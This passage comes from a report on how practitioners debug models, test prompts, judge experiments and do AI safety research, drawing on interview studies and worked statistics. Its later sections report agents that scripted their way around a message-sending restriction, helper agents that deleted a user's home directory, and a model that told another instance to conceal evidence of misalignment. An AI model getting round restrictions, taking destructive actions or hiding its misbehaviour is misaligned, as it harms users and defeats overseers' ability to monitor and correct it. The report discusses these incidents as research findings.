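$$\sum_{k=8}^{13}\binom{13}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{13} = \frac{2380}{8192} \approx 29\%$$

She learns more from the separate rows. All eight changes among the polite complaints were improvements, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times, and she had predicted that improvement. She hadn't predicted the damage to the thank-you notes, so she should check it on new ones.

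Whether to release the new prompt depends on what customers send. Suppose that only 3% of live emails are polite complaints and 10% are thank-you notes. The change in live accuracy would then be

$$0.03 \times \frac{8}{12} - 0.10 \times \frac{5}{10} = 0.02 - 0.05 = -0.03$$

The prompt that gained three points on the test set would lose three points in use. The developer had probably collected so many polite complaints because they were the failures she knew about. A test set built from past failures is good for detecting whether they recur, but its overall score is a poor estimate of live accuracy.

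She might add a line to the prompt saying that a thank-you for a solved problem is not a complaint, then run all 100 emails again. After a dozen rounds of this, she will have fitted the prompt to those emails, much as a practitioner can tune hyperparameters too closely to the validation data. A participant in Liang and colleagues' study was pleased with a prompt, then found it "just terrible" on a different set of inputs. The developer could catch this problem before customers do by testing the prompt on separate emails.

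Lee and Kahng's tool automates parts of the loop. When the user marks an answer as wrong, she writes down why, and the tool generates three similar inputs so that she can check whether her reason holds beyond that case. It then suggests a change to the prompt and re-runs every saved case. Lee and Kahng tested the tool on 16 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each person spent up to ten minutes with the tool and up to ten with a plain prompt editor. With the tool, people built larger test sets (14 cases on average, compared with 8), and the model's decisions on 20 new comments agreed more closely with their own. Agreement was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 without it, on a score that penalises both misses and false alarms.

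That result is promising for ten minutes' work, but the plain editor also lacked the suggested prompts and the generated cases, so the growing test set may not explain it. Lee and Kahng also ran the loop on simulated users with fixed rules about which comments were acceptable. Accuracy rose from 41% to 52% after one round and levelled off at about 59%, which is low for a yes-or-no decision.

### Standards that change during grading

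In the email example, the developer is assumed to know which answers are right. When the model writes a summary or a reply to a customer, she has to decide what counts as good, and she may change her mind as she reads the outputs.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for this. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. In the supplied task, the model had to extract up to three well-known people, organisations or other named things from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each one. Participants graded outputs as good or bad and thought aloud for up to 40 minutes.

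Their standards changed in two ways. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by rejecting any output with an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. The prompt said not to extract hashtags, which could be read in two ways. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said.

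This process is circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs but discover those criteria by grading. Scores from different days are also hard to compare, because the criteria may have changed. Suppose the developer grades 50 replies from her old prompt under a strict standard and accepts 30. She then relaxes the standard, grades 50 replies from a new prompt, and accepts 36. The increase may come from the new prompt or from the easier standard. If she regrades the old replies under the relaxed standard and accepts 37, the new prompt has probably not helped.

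A developer may revise a standard because she has learned something, such as that her instruction was ambiguous, or because she is excusing the model. The participants who relaxed their standard from "all" to "most" were adapting to what the model could do, much as the data science team came to see a 30% success rate more favourably. An observer often can't tell which reason applies, and the developer may not know either. She can guard against excusing the model by mixing the old and new replies and grading them without knowing which prompt produced each one.

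Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle people's criteria, since the criteria depended on the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. Their study can't show this, because participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool and worked on a supplied task instead of their own. Participants were also recruited through a Twitter post for people interested in checking automatic graders, so they may have been unusually thoughtful about grading. The finding that people change their criteria is still credible, since the researchers watched it happen instead of relying on participants' recollections. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) also lists evolving evaluation metrics among the barriers that earlier studies had found.

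Many teams ask another language model to do the grading, which is faster but adds another part that can fail. One of Liang and colleagues' participants estimated that 10% of the time, a failed test was the grader's mistake. When several models did badly on a set of questions, Shbita and colleagues compared the automatic grades with those of human experts, then corrected the reference answers and the grading, which raised one model's correctness score from 0.74 to 0.90. A team that trusted the original score might have spent time rewriting a prompt that had little wrong with it.

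People still do much of the checking. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation used human review, and 52% used a language model as a grader, often together with human review. Fifteen of the 20 teams they interviewed had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026) presents a tool for this problem and reports a survey in which 58% of developers said they tested AI features by hand. These figures suggest that the informal checks Lee and Kahng heard about are common, although surveys that recruit through professional networks can't show exactly how common they are.

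### When the provider replaces the model

An application can behave differently after a month even if its developer hasn't changed it. One of Liang and colleagues' participants had to make a minor change of model version that "broke almost everything", and the team had to rewrite many prompts. Another participant's code relied on answers being in a certain format and failed when a different model formatted them differently. Lyu and colleagues call this problem "change nothing, change everything", reversing an older saying among machine-learning engineers that changing anything changes everything. The older saying describes the entangled components discussed earlier.

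A model update can also make it hard to tell whether a prompt change helped. Suppose the complaint prompt gets 83 emails right on Monday. The provider updates the model on Wednesday, the developer revises the prompt on Thursday, and on Friday it gets 86 right. She may credit her revision. But if she runs Monday's prompt on the new model and it gets 89 right, her revision made the results worse, and the update hid the decline. Re-running the old prompt takes little effort and can prevent this mistake, provided she has kept a copy. Some of Liang and colleagues' participants had trouble finding earlier versions of their prompts.

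A better model can make old workarounds harmful. Builders of programming agents told Lyu and colleagues that the rules and fallback procedures they had added to make up for a weak model "turned into shackles" once the model improved. The engineers who patched their trained models with rules had a similar problem. A team can check whether a rule is still necessary by switching it off and re-running the tests, but only if the tests cover the cases the rule was written for.

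Some teams avoid the problem by staying with an old model. Pan and colleagues found a team that kept its old model running alongside the replacement because the new model broke existing workflows. Teams can do this only as long as the provider keeps the old model available.

### Why agents are harder to debug

A single prompt has one input and one output, but an agent might call a language model at every step as it reads a complaint, looks up the customer, finds the order, reads the refund policy, calculates an amount and writes a reply. The record of these steps, called a trace, can run to many pages. Faults can come from the model, from a tool, or from the harness, which is the surrounding software that passes information to the model and carries out its requests. They can also come from a combination of these, in which case, Lyu and colleagues point out, there may be no single faulty statement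 to repair.

The cause may be many steps before the symptom. Suppose the agent looks up the wrong customer with the same surname at step 2. Every later step can be correct for that customer, and the error first becomes visible at step 12, as a refund for the wrong amount. A developer who starts with the refund calculation will find nothing wrong there. Small error rates also compound over many steps. If each step has a 2% chance of a mistake and the agent never corrects its own mistakes, it completes 12 steps correctly 78% of the time and 50 steps only 36% of the time (0.98¹² and 0.98⁵⁰).

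For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners at one multinational organisation who worked with several agents at once. Seven were developers, and two were experts in other subjects with little knowledge of AI. All 12 described a steep learning curve with existing logs and interfaces. One complained that agents carry on "even though nothing went right", which lets an early mistake reach the end of a trace. Another could not interrupt a run and sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix. A third asked how to divide the credit for a result among three agents that had worked on it in a loop, and said nobody yet knew.

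These interviews, too, guided the design of a tool. XAGEN draws the trace as a flowchart and uses a language model to mark steps that may have failed. Eight people from the same organisation tried it and rated it above raw logs and a commercial dashboard. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether it helped participants find faults faster or more accurately. Such a measurement would be useful because people in the earlier studies of interpretability tools felt they understood plots they had misread.

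A developer who suspects step 2 can test her theory much like the engineer who restored a missing feature. She saves the state of the run after step 2, puts in the correct customer record, and lets the agent continue from there. If the refund is now right, the lookup probably caused the error. If it is still wrong, there is at least one more fault in a later step. This test requires a record of the information the agent had at each step as well as its output. Shbita and colleagues likewise recommend logging every tool call and splitting the trace into separate steps. In one of their cases, an agent that repaired computer systems kept naming components that didn't exist, and the team reduced these errors by describing the available tools more fully in the prompt.

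One successful re-run proves little, however, because an agent can behave differently each time. A participant in Lyu and colleagues' study could run the same model and harness twice and get different scores, and didn't know whether to blame chance or the design. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a fault appears in 30% of runs and a fix does nothing, five runs in a row will still be clean 17% of the time. A developer needs nine clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, or 59 if the fault appears in only 5% of runs. At ten minutes each, one after another, nine runs take an hour and a half and 59 take almost ten hours. She could run them in parallel, but she would still have to pay for them, and one of Lyu and colleagues' participants said that testing every code change this way would be too expensive.

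Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people, 18 of whom said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's work was good. Fifteen of the 20 worked at large technology companies, so a lack of money or staff is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also surveyed 80 people who build such agents, and between 71% and 95% agreed with each of the five changes in working practice that the interviews had suggested. That is much stronger support than Wan and colleagues found for their interviewees' claims, but the test was easier to pass because Lyu and colleagues' survey had no comparison group and asked people whether they agreed with the researchers' conclusions.

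Many teams deal with these difficulties by giving agents less freedom. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of the 60 people who answered the question said their agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. A short trace is easier to read. A person who checks the customer's name at step 3 also stops the wrong refund before the agent calculates it. Some agents can only read data and make suggestions, so their mistakes do less damage.

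These figures come from 2025, and some of the agents that Lyu and colleagues heard about in 2026 had far more freedom. One spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on sending messages. Another started several thousand helper agents, which took in more text than they could keep track of, lost their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. A developer who looked only at the delete command would miss the cause, which was that the agents had lost their instructions earlier. Four-fifths of the survey's respondents thought that enforcing such restrictions outside the prompt was effective, for example by blocking dangerous commands or requiring a person's approval. Such a block works even if the agent has lost its instructions and nobody has found the fault yet.

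## How much experimental judgment can be written down?

The experimental judgment in these studies falls into four kinds: facts about a particular system, general rules of thumb, recognition of patterns, and estimates of an experiment's value. Some of it could be written down but hasn't been, and some may be a skill that even good instructions wouldn't teach. For example, a team can block a dangerous command with one line of code, but few teams could write a rule for deciding which odd result deserves a week of work.

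### Facts, rules, patterns and estimates

The car-loan project that Passi and Jackson describe depended on a fact about a particular system, that applicants with poor credit can still earn good salaries. This fact would fit on one line of a data sheet, but it had not been written down. It is harder to know beforehand which of many such facts a newcomer will need. A company could measure this difficulty by asking a departing engineer to write handover notes and counting how many of her successor's questions they answer. If the notes answer 10 of 40 questions and colleagues can answer the other 30 in a sentence each, the missing facts were easy to write down but hard to choose in advance.

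Rules of thumb are also easy to state, but practitioners follow different ones. Nine of the engineers in Shankar and colleagues' interviews would add features before changing the model, while the experienced participants who debugged the room classifier began with the model's design and left the images until last. Both habits may suit the people who have them. If so, a useful rule would need conditions, such as "if the model already works in production, start with the data." A researcher could test whether experts can supply these conditions by giving some beginners the bare rule and others the rule with its conditions, then comparing their work on new projects. If the conditions didn't help, the experts would have left out something important, though they might succeed on a second attempt.

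Pattern recognition seems harder to write down. At the advertising company, new engineers learned alert patterns by shadowing a colleague, so the company evidently did not think a manual was enough. But it also hoped that a model could learn from a log of past responses, and people may likewise learn from examples what they can't learn from rules. Suppose newcomers classify 55% of old alerts correctly without help, 60% with an expert's written rules and 80% after studying 100 solved cases, while the expert classifies 85% correctly. The rules would then have closed a sixth of the gap between the newcomers and the expert, and the examples five-sixths.

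The scientists who tuned hyperparameters by hand because they could predict what a setting would do were estimating the value of an experiment. Nobody checked their predictions. A researcher could check such estimates by asking for the probability *p* that each experiment will succeed and scoring the forecasts afterwards:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *o* is 1 if the experiment succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a lower score is better. Suppose 20 of 100 experiments succeed. Someone who knows only that rate and always forecasts 20% scores 0.16. An expert gives 25 of the experiments a 60% chance, and 15 of them succeed. She gives the other 75 a 7% chance, and five succeed, so she scores about 0.11. She then writes down how she makes her forecasts, and a colleague uses her instructions to forecast the next 100 experiments. If he also scores about 0.11, she has written down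 most of what she knows, but if he scores 0.16, her instructions conveyed almost nothing.

### When someone can't explain a choice

An interviewee who says "it was just a feeling" couldn't explain her choice to that interviewer in the time they had, but someone else may be able to explain it. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study never mentioned the position of the stockings, yet the researchers described its influence on their choices in one sentence. A researcher could similarly show an expert many loss plots, change one detail at a time, and record when she becomes suspicious. That might reveal a rule she has never noticed herself using.

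An expert can give an explanation that sounds complete but leaves out a cue she uses without thinking, and a beginner who follows it will do worse than she does. The best evidence of whether her judgment has been written down comes from giving the written version to someone else and seeing how well they do. Experts have written a good deal of advice on training neural networks, so we can see where it stops being enough.

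### A rule that takes two emails to test

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) because, as far as he could tell, few people had documented how to avoid errors in training. One of his rules is to "overfit a single batch" before training on all the data. The practitioner trains on a few examples, as few as two, and if the loss doesn't reach its lowest possible value, something is broken.

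Suppose the email engineer picks one complaint and one thank-you note. An untrained model that gives each category a 50% probability has a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. A working network can easily memorise two emails, so the loss should fall almost to zero, but it stays at 0.69. A faulty line of code may be replacing every word with the same symbol before the text reaches the network. The two inputs would then be identical but have different labels, so the model could do no better than answer 50% for both. Karpathy also advises looking at the data immediately before they enter the network, which would reveal the fault.

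A beginner can follow this rule in minutes, but she still has to interpret the result. If the loss stops at 0.05, she must decide whether to train for longer, change the learning rate or look for a bug. If it reaches zero, she has excluded only some faults, because a network can memorise swapped labels as easily as correct ones. Karpathy gives the example of a programmer who flips images left to right but forgets to flip their labels. The network may still work fairly well, because it can learn to detect the flipped images and reverse its answers.

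Some of his advice is exact, such as starting with a learning rate of 0.0003 when using Adam, a common training algorithm. Other advice depends on experience. He likes to watch how a model's predictions on a fixed set of examples change during training, and writes that one can often feel the network "struggle" if the predictions wiggle too much. Anyone can plot these predictions, but he doesn't explain how much wiggling is too much. Readers might learn that better from a collection of plots of healthy and faulty runs than from a sentence.

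Karpathy recommends being "paranoid", an attitude that some of the engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study had acquired from past bugs. Readers probably can't learn from that advice which line of code to doubt. Even an expert's sense of when to stop training can be wrong. Karpathy once accidentally left a model training over the winter break and returned to find that it had reached state-of-the-art performance.

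### Which settings to leave alone

The *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023), a longer guide by five researchers and engineers, concentrates on tuning. Its chapter *A scientific approach to improving model performance* divides hyperparameters into three groups for each experiment. A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the practitioner wants to measure. A nuisance hyperparameter has to be tuned separately for each value of the scientific one to make the comparison fair. A fixed hyperparameter stays the same throughout, so the conclusion may not hold for its other values.

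Suppose the email engineer wants to know whether four layers work better than two. She tries three learning rates with each and measures validation accuracy:

| Learning rate | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 84% |
| 0.001 | 88% | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 85% | 89% |

If she had fixed the learning rate at 0.01, two layers would have won by six points. When each model has its own best learning rate, four layers win by one. (A difference of one point could be due to chance, so she should repeat the best runs before adopting the larger model.)

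This comparison takes six runs. If she also tunes weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights, with three values, she needs 18. Adding three activation functions, which determine how each unit in the network responds to its input, brings the total to 54. At four GPU-hours each, the 54 runs take 216 GPU-hours, compared with 72 if she fixes the activation function. Godbole and colleagues recommend fixing a hyperparameter when the resulting caveat is less of a burden than tuning it.

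To apply that rule, she has to estimate how strongly the activation function interacts with the number of layers. Doing the runs would be the surest way to find out, but she hopes to avoid them, so she must rely on earlier projects or other people's results. Godbole and colleagues have written down some of these estimates. The learning rate usually interacts with other changes, and the best weight decay typically depends on model size. For a less familiar setting, she would have to make her own estimate.

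She also has to decide how many combinations to try. Godbole and colleagues admit that it is very hard to know when a search has covered enough. They recommend trying as many as resources allow and "calibrating your intuitive confidence" by looking at many plots of the results. Part of that judgment can be written down as a calculation. If 5% of settings are good, 60 random trials give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are good, the same chance requires 299 trials. But the practitioner doesn't know what share of settings is good, and estimating it from plots seems to need experience.

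In the introduction to their guide, Godbole and colleagues complain that papers leave out the process behind their results to present a cleaner story. They also report that experts readily admit some of what they do may not be well justified. Some apparent expertise may therefore be habit, and writing it down lets other people test it. Writing the guide also showed them how many questions about everyday practice nobody had answered. They could not have written their material on training failures two years earlier, because it relies on recent research. So when experts can't explain something, it may be because nobody understands it yet.

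### Ten expert rules in a debugging tool

Both guides draw on their authors' experience, which makes it hard to tell how much they would help a beginner. Schoop, Huang and Hartmann (2021) turned similar advice into software, called UMLAUT, and tested it on people. UMLAUT attaches to a program that trains a neural network. It checks the model's structure before training and its behaviour after each epoch, or complete pass through the training data. When the program breaks one of ten rules, UMLAUT explains the problem and suggests a correction, often with example code.

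Several rules are simple limits. The tool warns the user if the learning rate is above 0.01 or below 0.0000001, or if the input data go outside the range from −1 to 1. Another rule warns of possible data leakage if validation accuracy is higher than training accuracy or goes above 95% after the third epoch. The email model that scored 99% because of the folder names would trigger this warning. A model without leakage that reached 96% would also trigger it, so the user would have to work out whether there was any leakage.

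UMLAUT's rule for overfitting shows what can get lost when a programmer turns expertise into a check. Overfitting means learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. An expert looks for a lasting rise in validation loss while training loss keeps falling. UMLAUT compares only the latest epoch with the one before. If validation loss has levelled off and is equally likely to move slightly up or down each time, the tool has a 50% chance of a false alarm at every epoch and a 99.9% chance of at least one over ten epochs (1 − 0.5¹⁰).

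Schoop and colleagues expected such mistakes. In their invented example, a park ranger training a model to recognise birds gets a second overfitting warning, looks at the whole curve and decides to ignore the warning. The ranger supplies judgment that the check lacks, but a programmer could build some of that judgment into the check by requiring five rises in a row. With the same random movements, any given run of five epochs would meet that requirement only once in 32 times.

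In the evaluation, 15 participants found and fixed significantly more bugs with UMLAUT than in a baseline condition. This suggests that beginners can use some expert knowledge without years of experience. But the tool also shows code, plots and explanations on one screen, so its rules may not account for all of the improvement.

Schoop and colleagues describe experts' debugging knowledge as tacit, but the ten rules they collected were already written down in lecture notes, courses, textbooks, blogs and the default settings of existing software. Beginners may still have lacked a way to know which rule applied to their program, and the tool provided that at the right moment.

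UMLAUT was less good at identifying the exact fault. In a test on 52 faulty programs reported in *DeepFD* (2022), which presents a competing tool, UMLAUT detected a fault in 50 but diagnosed only 14 correctly. Detecting 50 is not very informative, because a tool that always raised an alarm would have detected all 52. Many of UMLAUT's alarms were false because it is designed for models that sort things into categories, and the test included other kinds. According to *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024), the UMLAUT evaluation was mostly about usefulness to developers. Its result is compatible with the low diagnosis score, since a person can benefit from a prompt to look again even if the diagnosis is wrong.

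Some debugging has no agreed procedure that could be built into a tool. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) report that practitioners looking for bugs in image models used explanations in no standard order. Each case may need its own order, or nobody may have worked out a good one yet.

### What AI agents learn without an apprenticeship

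AI systems provide a different kind of evidence because language models learn largely from recorded work, such as papers, code and forum posts, without working alongside an expert. If an agent shows good experimental judgment, then those records and training on tasks that a computer can score were enough to produce it. Poor judgment is harder to interpret, because the agent may lack a skill that can't be written down or knowledge that nobody happened to write down. Agents also fail for other reasons, such as losing track of their instructions.

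Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional GPU credits. The two papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

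The agents did all the engineering, including surveying the literature, repairing failing machines and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Those collaborators work on AI research, evaluation or policy, so even informed people can be wrong about which parts of research are hard to hand over to agents.

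Reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable but criticised how the agents tested them. The agent working on data detection considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

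Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this with a written rule. Agents in earlier trials had explored too little, so the researchers told later agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. The agent working on personas still stopped exploring after five hours. A time limit is easy to write down, but it doesn't specify what counts as enough exploration. The researchers also asked a stronger model to improve the agents' instructions using records of the earlier failures, but it made sweeping changes based on single cases, and none seemed to solve the main problems.

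The agents could also get useful written criticism by sending drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, such as the use of hand-picked examples. But the AI reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of giving the serious objections priority. A review form with a field for the paper's single most serious flaw might have helped.

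This doesn't show that such judgment can't be codified, because both papers also broke an explicit rule, the conference's nine-page limit. The researchers repeated the data-detection task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. It used up its $3,000 model budget in just over two days, whereas the Claude agents had left more than half of theirs unspent. It also ran experiments that were too small, but it found a real dataset with the kind of change it was supposed to detect.

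The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The study had no comparison group of human newcomers given the same six days, and the original authors took much longer, so it doesn't show that an ordinary researcher would have chosen better experiments in that time.

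### When a score replaces judgment

Agents did much better when people had defined success in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), in small language models. These agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a stronger model can't explain the difference from Kirgis and colleagues' results. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

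For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the starting result and the best possible one. For example, raising a result from 60% to 80%, when the best possible is 100%, closes half the gap. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which heavily penalises a poor result on any of them. If a method closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another, the geometric mean is √(0.50 × 0.02) = 10%, while the ordinary average is 26%. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. So people had already decided what to measure, how to weigh the results and how much harm to accept.

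For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Someone who had seen such a result might have corrected the idea in an afternoon. The agents also had more chances to be lucky, because their best method came from roughly 150, while people supplied about four ideas per behaviour. If all the methods were equally good and the scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would average about 2.6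 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0. Luck does not explain everything, since the agents' leading methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 where they started from a human idea. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on tasks like these. But both groups began with a survey of published research, so all the agents could draw on written human knowledge. In a test on sycophancy, removing the survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this result is only suggestive because it compares a single run of each kind. The agents also relied heavily on established methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used variations of one technique based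 on earlier work.

These results are good evidence that published knowledge and quick feedback can be enough to find useful experiments, but weaker evidence that anyone has written down how to estimate an experiment's value. When an attempt takes half an hour of training, an agent can make many bad guesses and still succeed, much like the automated searches in the OpenML log. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only in long, expensive runs. They propose training a model to forecast whether a method will work before anyone tries it. If the model could forecast the results of new experiments as well as experts do, that would show that records of past work contain enough information to estimate an experiment's value, even if nobody could state the rule the model used.

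Deciding whether a benchmark measures the right thing also takes judgment, and an agent that reliably improves the score may be no help with that. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research involves important "fuzzy" tasks, many of which are hard to supervise, so both people and agents could miss systematic errors in the results.

### Work that Claude "leads"

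In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and it sells Claude.

If the figures are roughly right, Claude now makes many decisions that researchers at the company used to make. But its share could also have risen because the total grew. Suppose the figure counted projects, and Claude led one of 100 in February. If people kept leading the other 99 and the company added 34 small projects led by Claude, Claude's share would be 35 of 134, or 26%, even though it had taken over none of people's projects. The company may also have handed over the work that is easiest to score, as in Chen and colleagues' study.

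Coverage of an essay that Anthropic published in June 2026 suggests that people still made important judgments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. According to The Decoder, Anthropic expected efficiency to keep improving while people decided the direction. People might keep those tasks because Claude does them badly, or because the company is being careful. Independent researchers could learn more by examining a random sample of the projects Claude "led" and recording who chose the question, who interpreted the results and who decided to stop.

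## What do the studies miss about safety research at frontier laboratories?

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Its safety researchers investigate whether a model deceives its users, helps with dangerous requests or gets around restrictions, and they look for ways to prevent this. Like other practitioners, they debug models and choose experiments, but hardly anyone in the studies described so far had this job. How well the findings apply to safety researchers depends on how closely their work resembles the participants' work.

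### Who took part in the earlier studies

In *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) argued that most studies of practitioners had drawn participants from large technology companies and universities because researchers could reach people there more easily. They cited 13 examples, including Kim and colleagues' two studies at Microsoft, Kaur and colleagues' census exercise, and Passi and Jackson's fieldwork. To find out what these samples had missed, they interviewed 17 people elsewhere, mostly at start-ups. The smallest companies had fewer than 15 employees, and the largest had about 100 engineers.

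The 17 interviewees had many of the same problems as practitioners at large companies, such as inconsistent data and managers who expected too much. But a lack of money changed how they experimented. Training a model twice on the same data can produce two models with different faults, so large companies often train several and release the best. Only one interviewee worked at a company that did this. A start-up that analysed videos of dogs couldn't afford it, and its model sometimes got worse when retrained on more data, so the team avoided adding new data until users' needs made it necessary. The findings about data and communication therefore applied in a different kind of organisation, but those about the pace of experiments did not.

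Judging by their jobs and projects, most participants at large technology companies seem to have worked on products. Microsoft's first interviews were in 2014, more than a year before OpenAI was founded, and its 2019 study covered teams that added machine learning to the company's software. Passi's colleagues predicted which customers would cancel their subscriptions. The closest exceptions are the 28 people with experience in technical AI safety who supplied ideas for Chen and colleagues' comparison with AI agents. Chen and colleagues scored those ideas but did not study how people arrived at them.

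### Questions without an agreed answer

An engineer at a website-builder company can check whether a new model brings in more subscriptions, but a safety researcher who wants to know how often a model conceals its mistakes must first decide what counts as concealment.

Suppose two researchers read the same 200 transcripts of a model at work. Each marks 20 as concealment, but only 10 of these are the same. They gave the same verdict on 180 transcripts, or 90%, which sounds high. But if each had marked 20 at random, they would have agreed on about 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

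$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

The measured rate of concealment is 5% if both researchers have to mark a transcript and 15% if one is enough. A team that switched from the first rule to the second could triple the measured rate without changing the model.

The earlier findings that graders changed their criteria as they read should therefore apply to safety research. Safety researchers should also expect a measure to stop tracking what they care about. One of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees worked on a recommendation system that began suggesting fuzzy pictures and "weird" content after the team trained it to attract clicks.

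It is less clear that safety researchers can follow the engineers' advice to agree on a product metric and reject any change that doesn't improve it. Users may enjoy flattery, for example, so their satisfaction could rise as a model becomes more sycophantic. Another of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees had learned from users' feedback which errors mattered most. That works for bad translations, but users won't complain about a deception they haven't noticed.

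Some safety questions do have answers that people can check. An expert can tell whether instructions for making a known poison would work, and Chen and colleagues' agents worked on behaviours that already had benchmarks. The earlier research on testing and tuning should be a better guide for questions like these.

### A few expensive training runs

Training a frontier model costs far too much for the quick experiments that product engineers prefer, so researchers try ideas on smaller models and hope the results hold for larger ones.

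Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research organisation Epoch AI. One said that some new training methods had never worked on small models but worked on large ones, so a small experiment can lead a team to reject a good idea. The two participants who dealt directly with large experiments described organising and monitoring them as a major challenge, and one painstakingly maintained a spreadsheet of training jobs. Participants with small experiments barely mentioned this work.

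A laboratory that can afford only one run of each kind may also be unable to tell whether a difference is due to luck. Suppose it trains one model with its old method and one with a new method, then tests each on 10,000 conversations. The first misbehaves in 3% and the second in 2%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points, so the improvement looks secure. But suppose that repeated runs of the same method differ from each other, with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of

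$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

A one-point improvement could easily be chance, because results vary from one training run to the next. Testing each model on a million conversations would hardly help, and the laboratory would need more training runs. In this respect, the start-up with the dog videos resembles a frontier laboratory more than Microsoft's product teams do, because it couldn't afford to retrain a model just to see how much the result varied.

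Safety researchers should still benefit from quick checks before an expensive run, such as confirming that the model can memorise two examples. They also have more reason than most engineers to think carefully about each experiment. The advice to run as many experiments as possible is doubtful for large training runs, though it may suit the many safety experiments that use only a small model or new prompts for a model that is already trained.

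### Rare and hidden failures

Practitioners in the earlier studies usually started from visible errors and prioritized the common ones, but in safety research the most important failure may be very rare.

Tests that find no failures give limited reassurance about rare ones. After *n* clean tests, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 10,000 test conversations, that is 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 failures in ten million conversations. Releasing a model in stages, as product engineers do, may not help much if the failure occurs only in unusual circumstances that the first users don't encounter.

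Failures can also be hard to find because the model conceals them. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that in some incidents at OpenAI, the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such overt misbehaviour, but wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less often, because they might have learned to evade detection.

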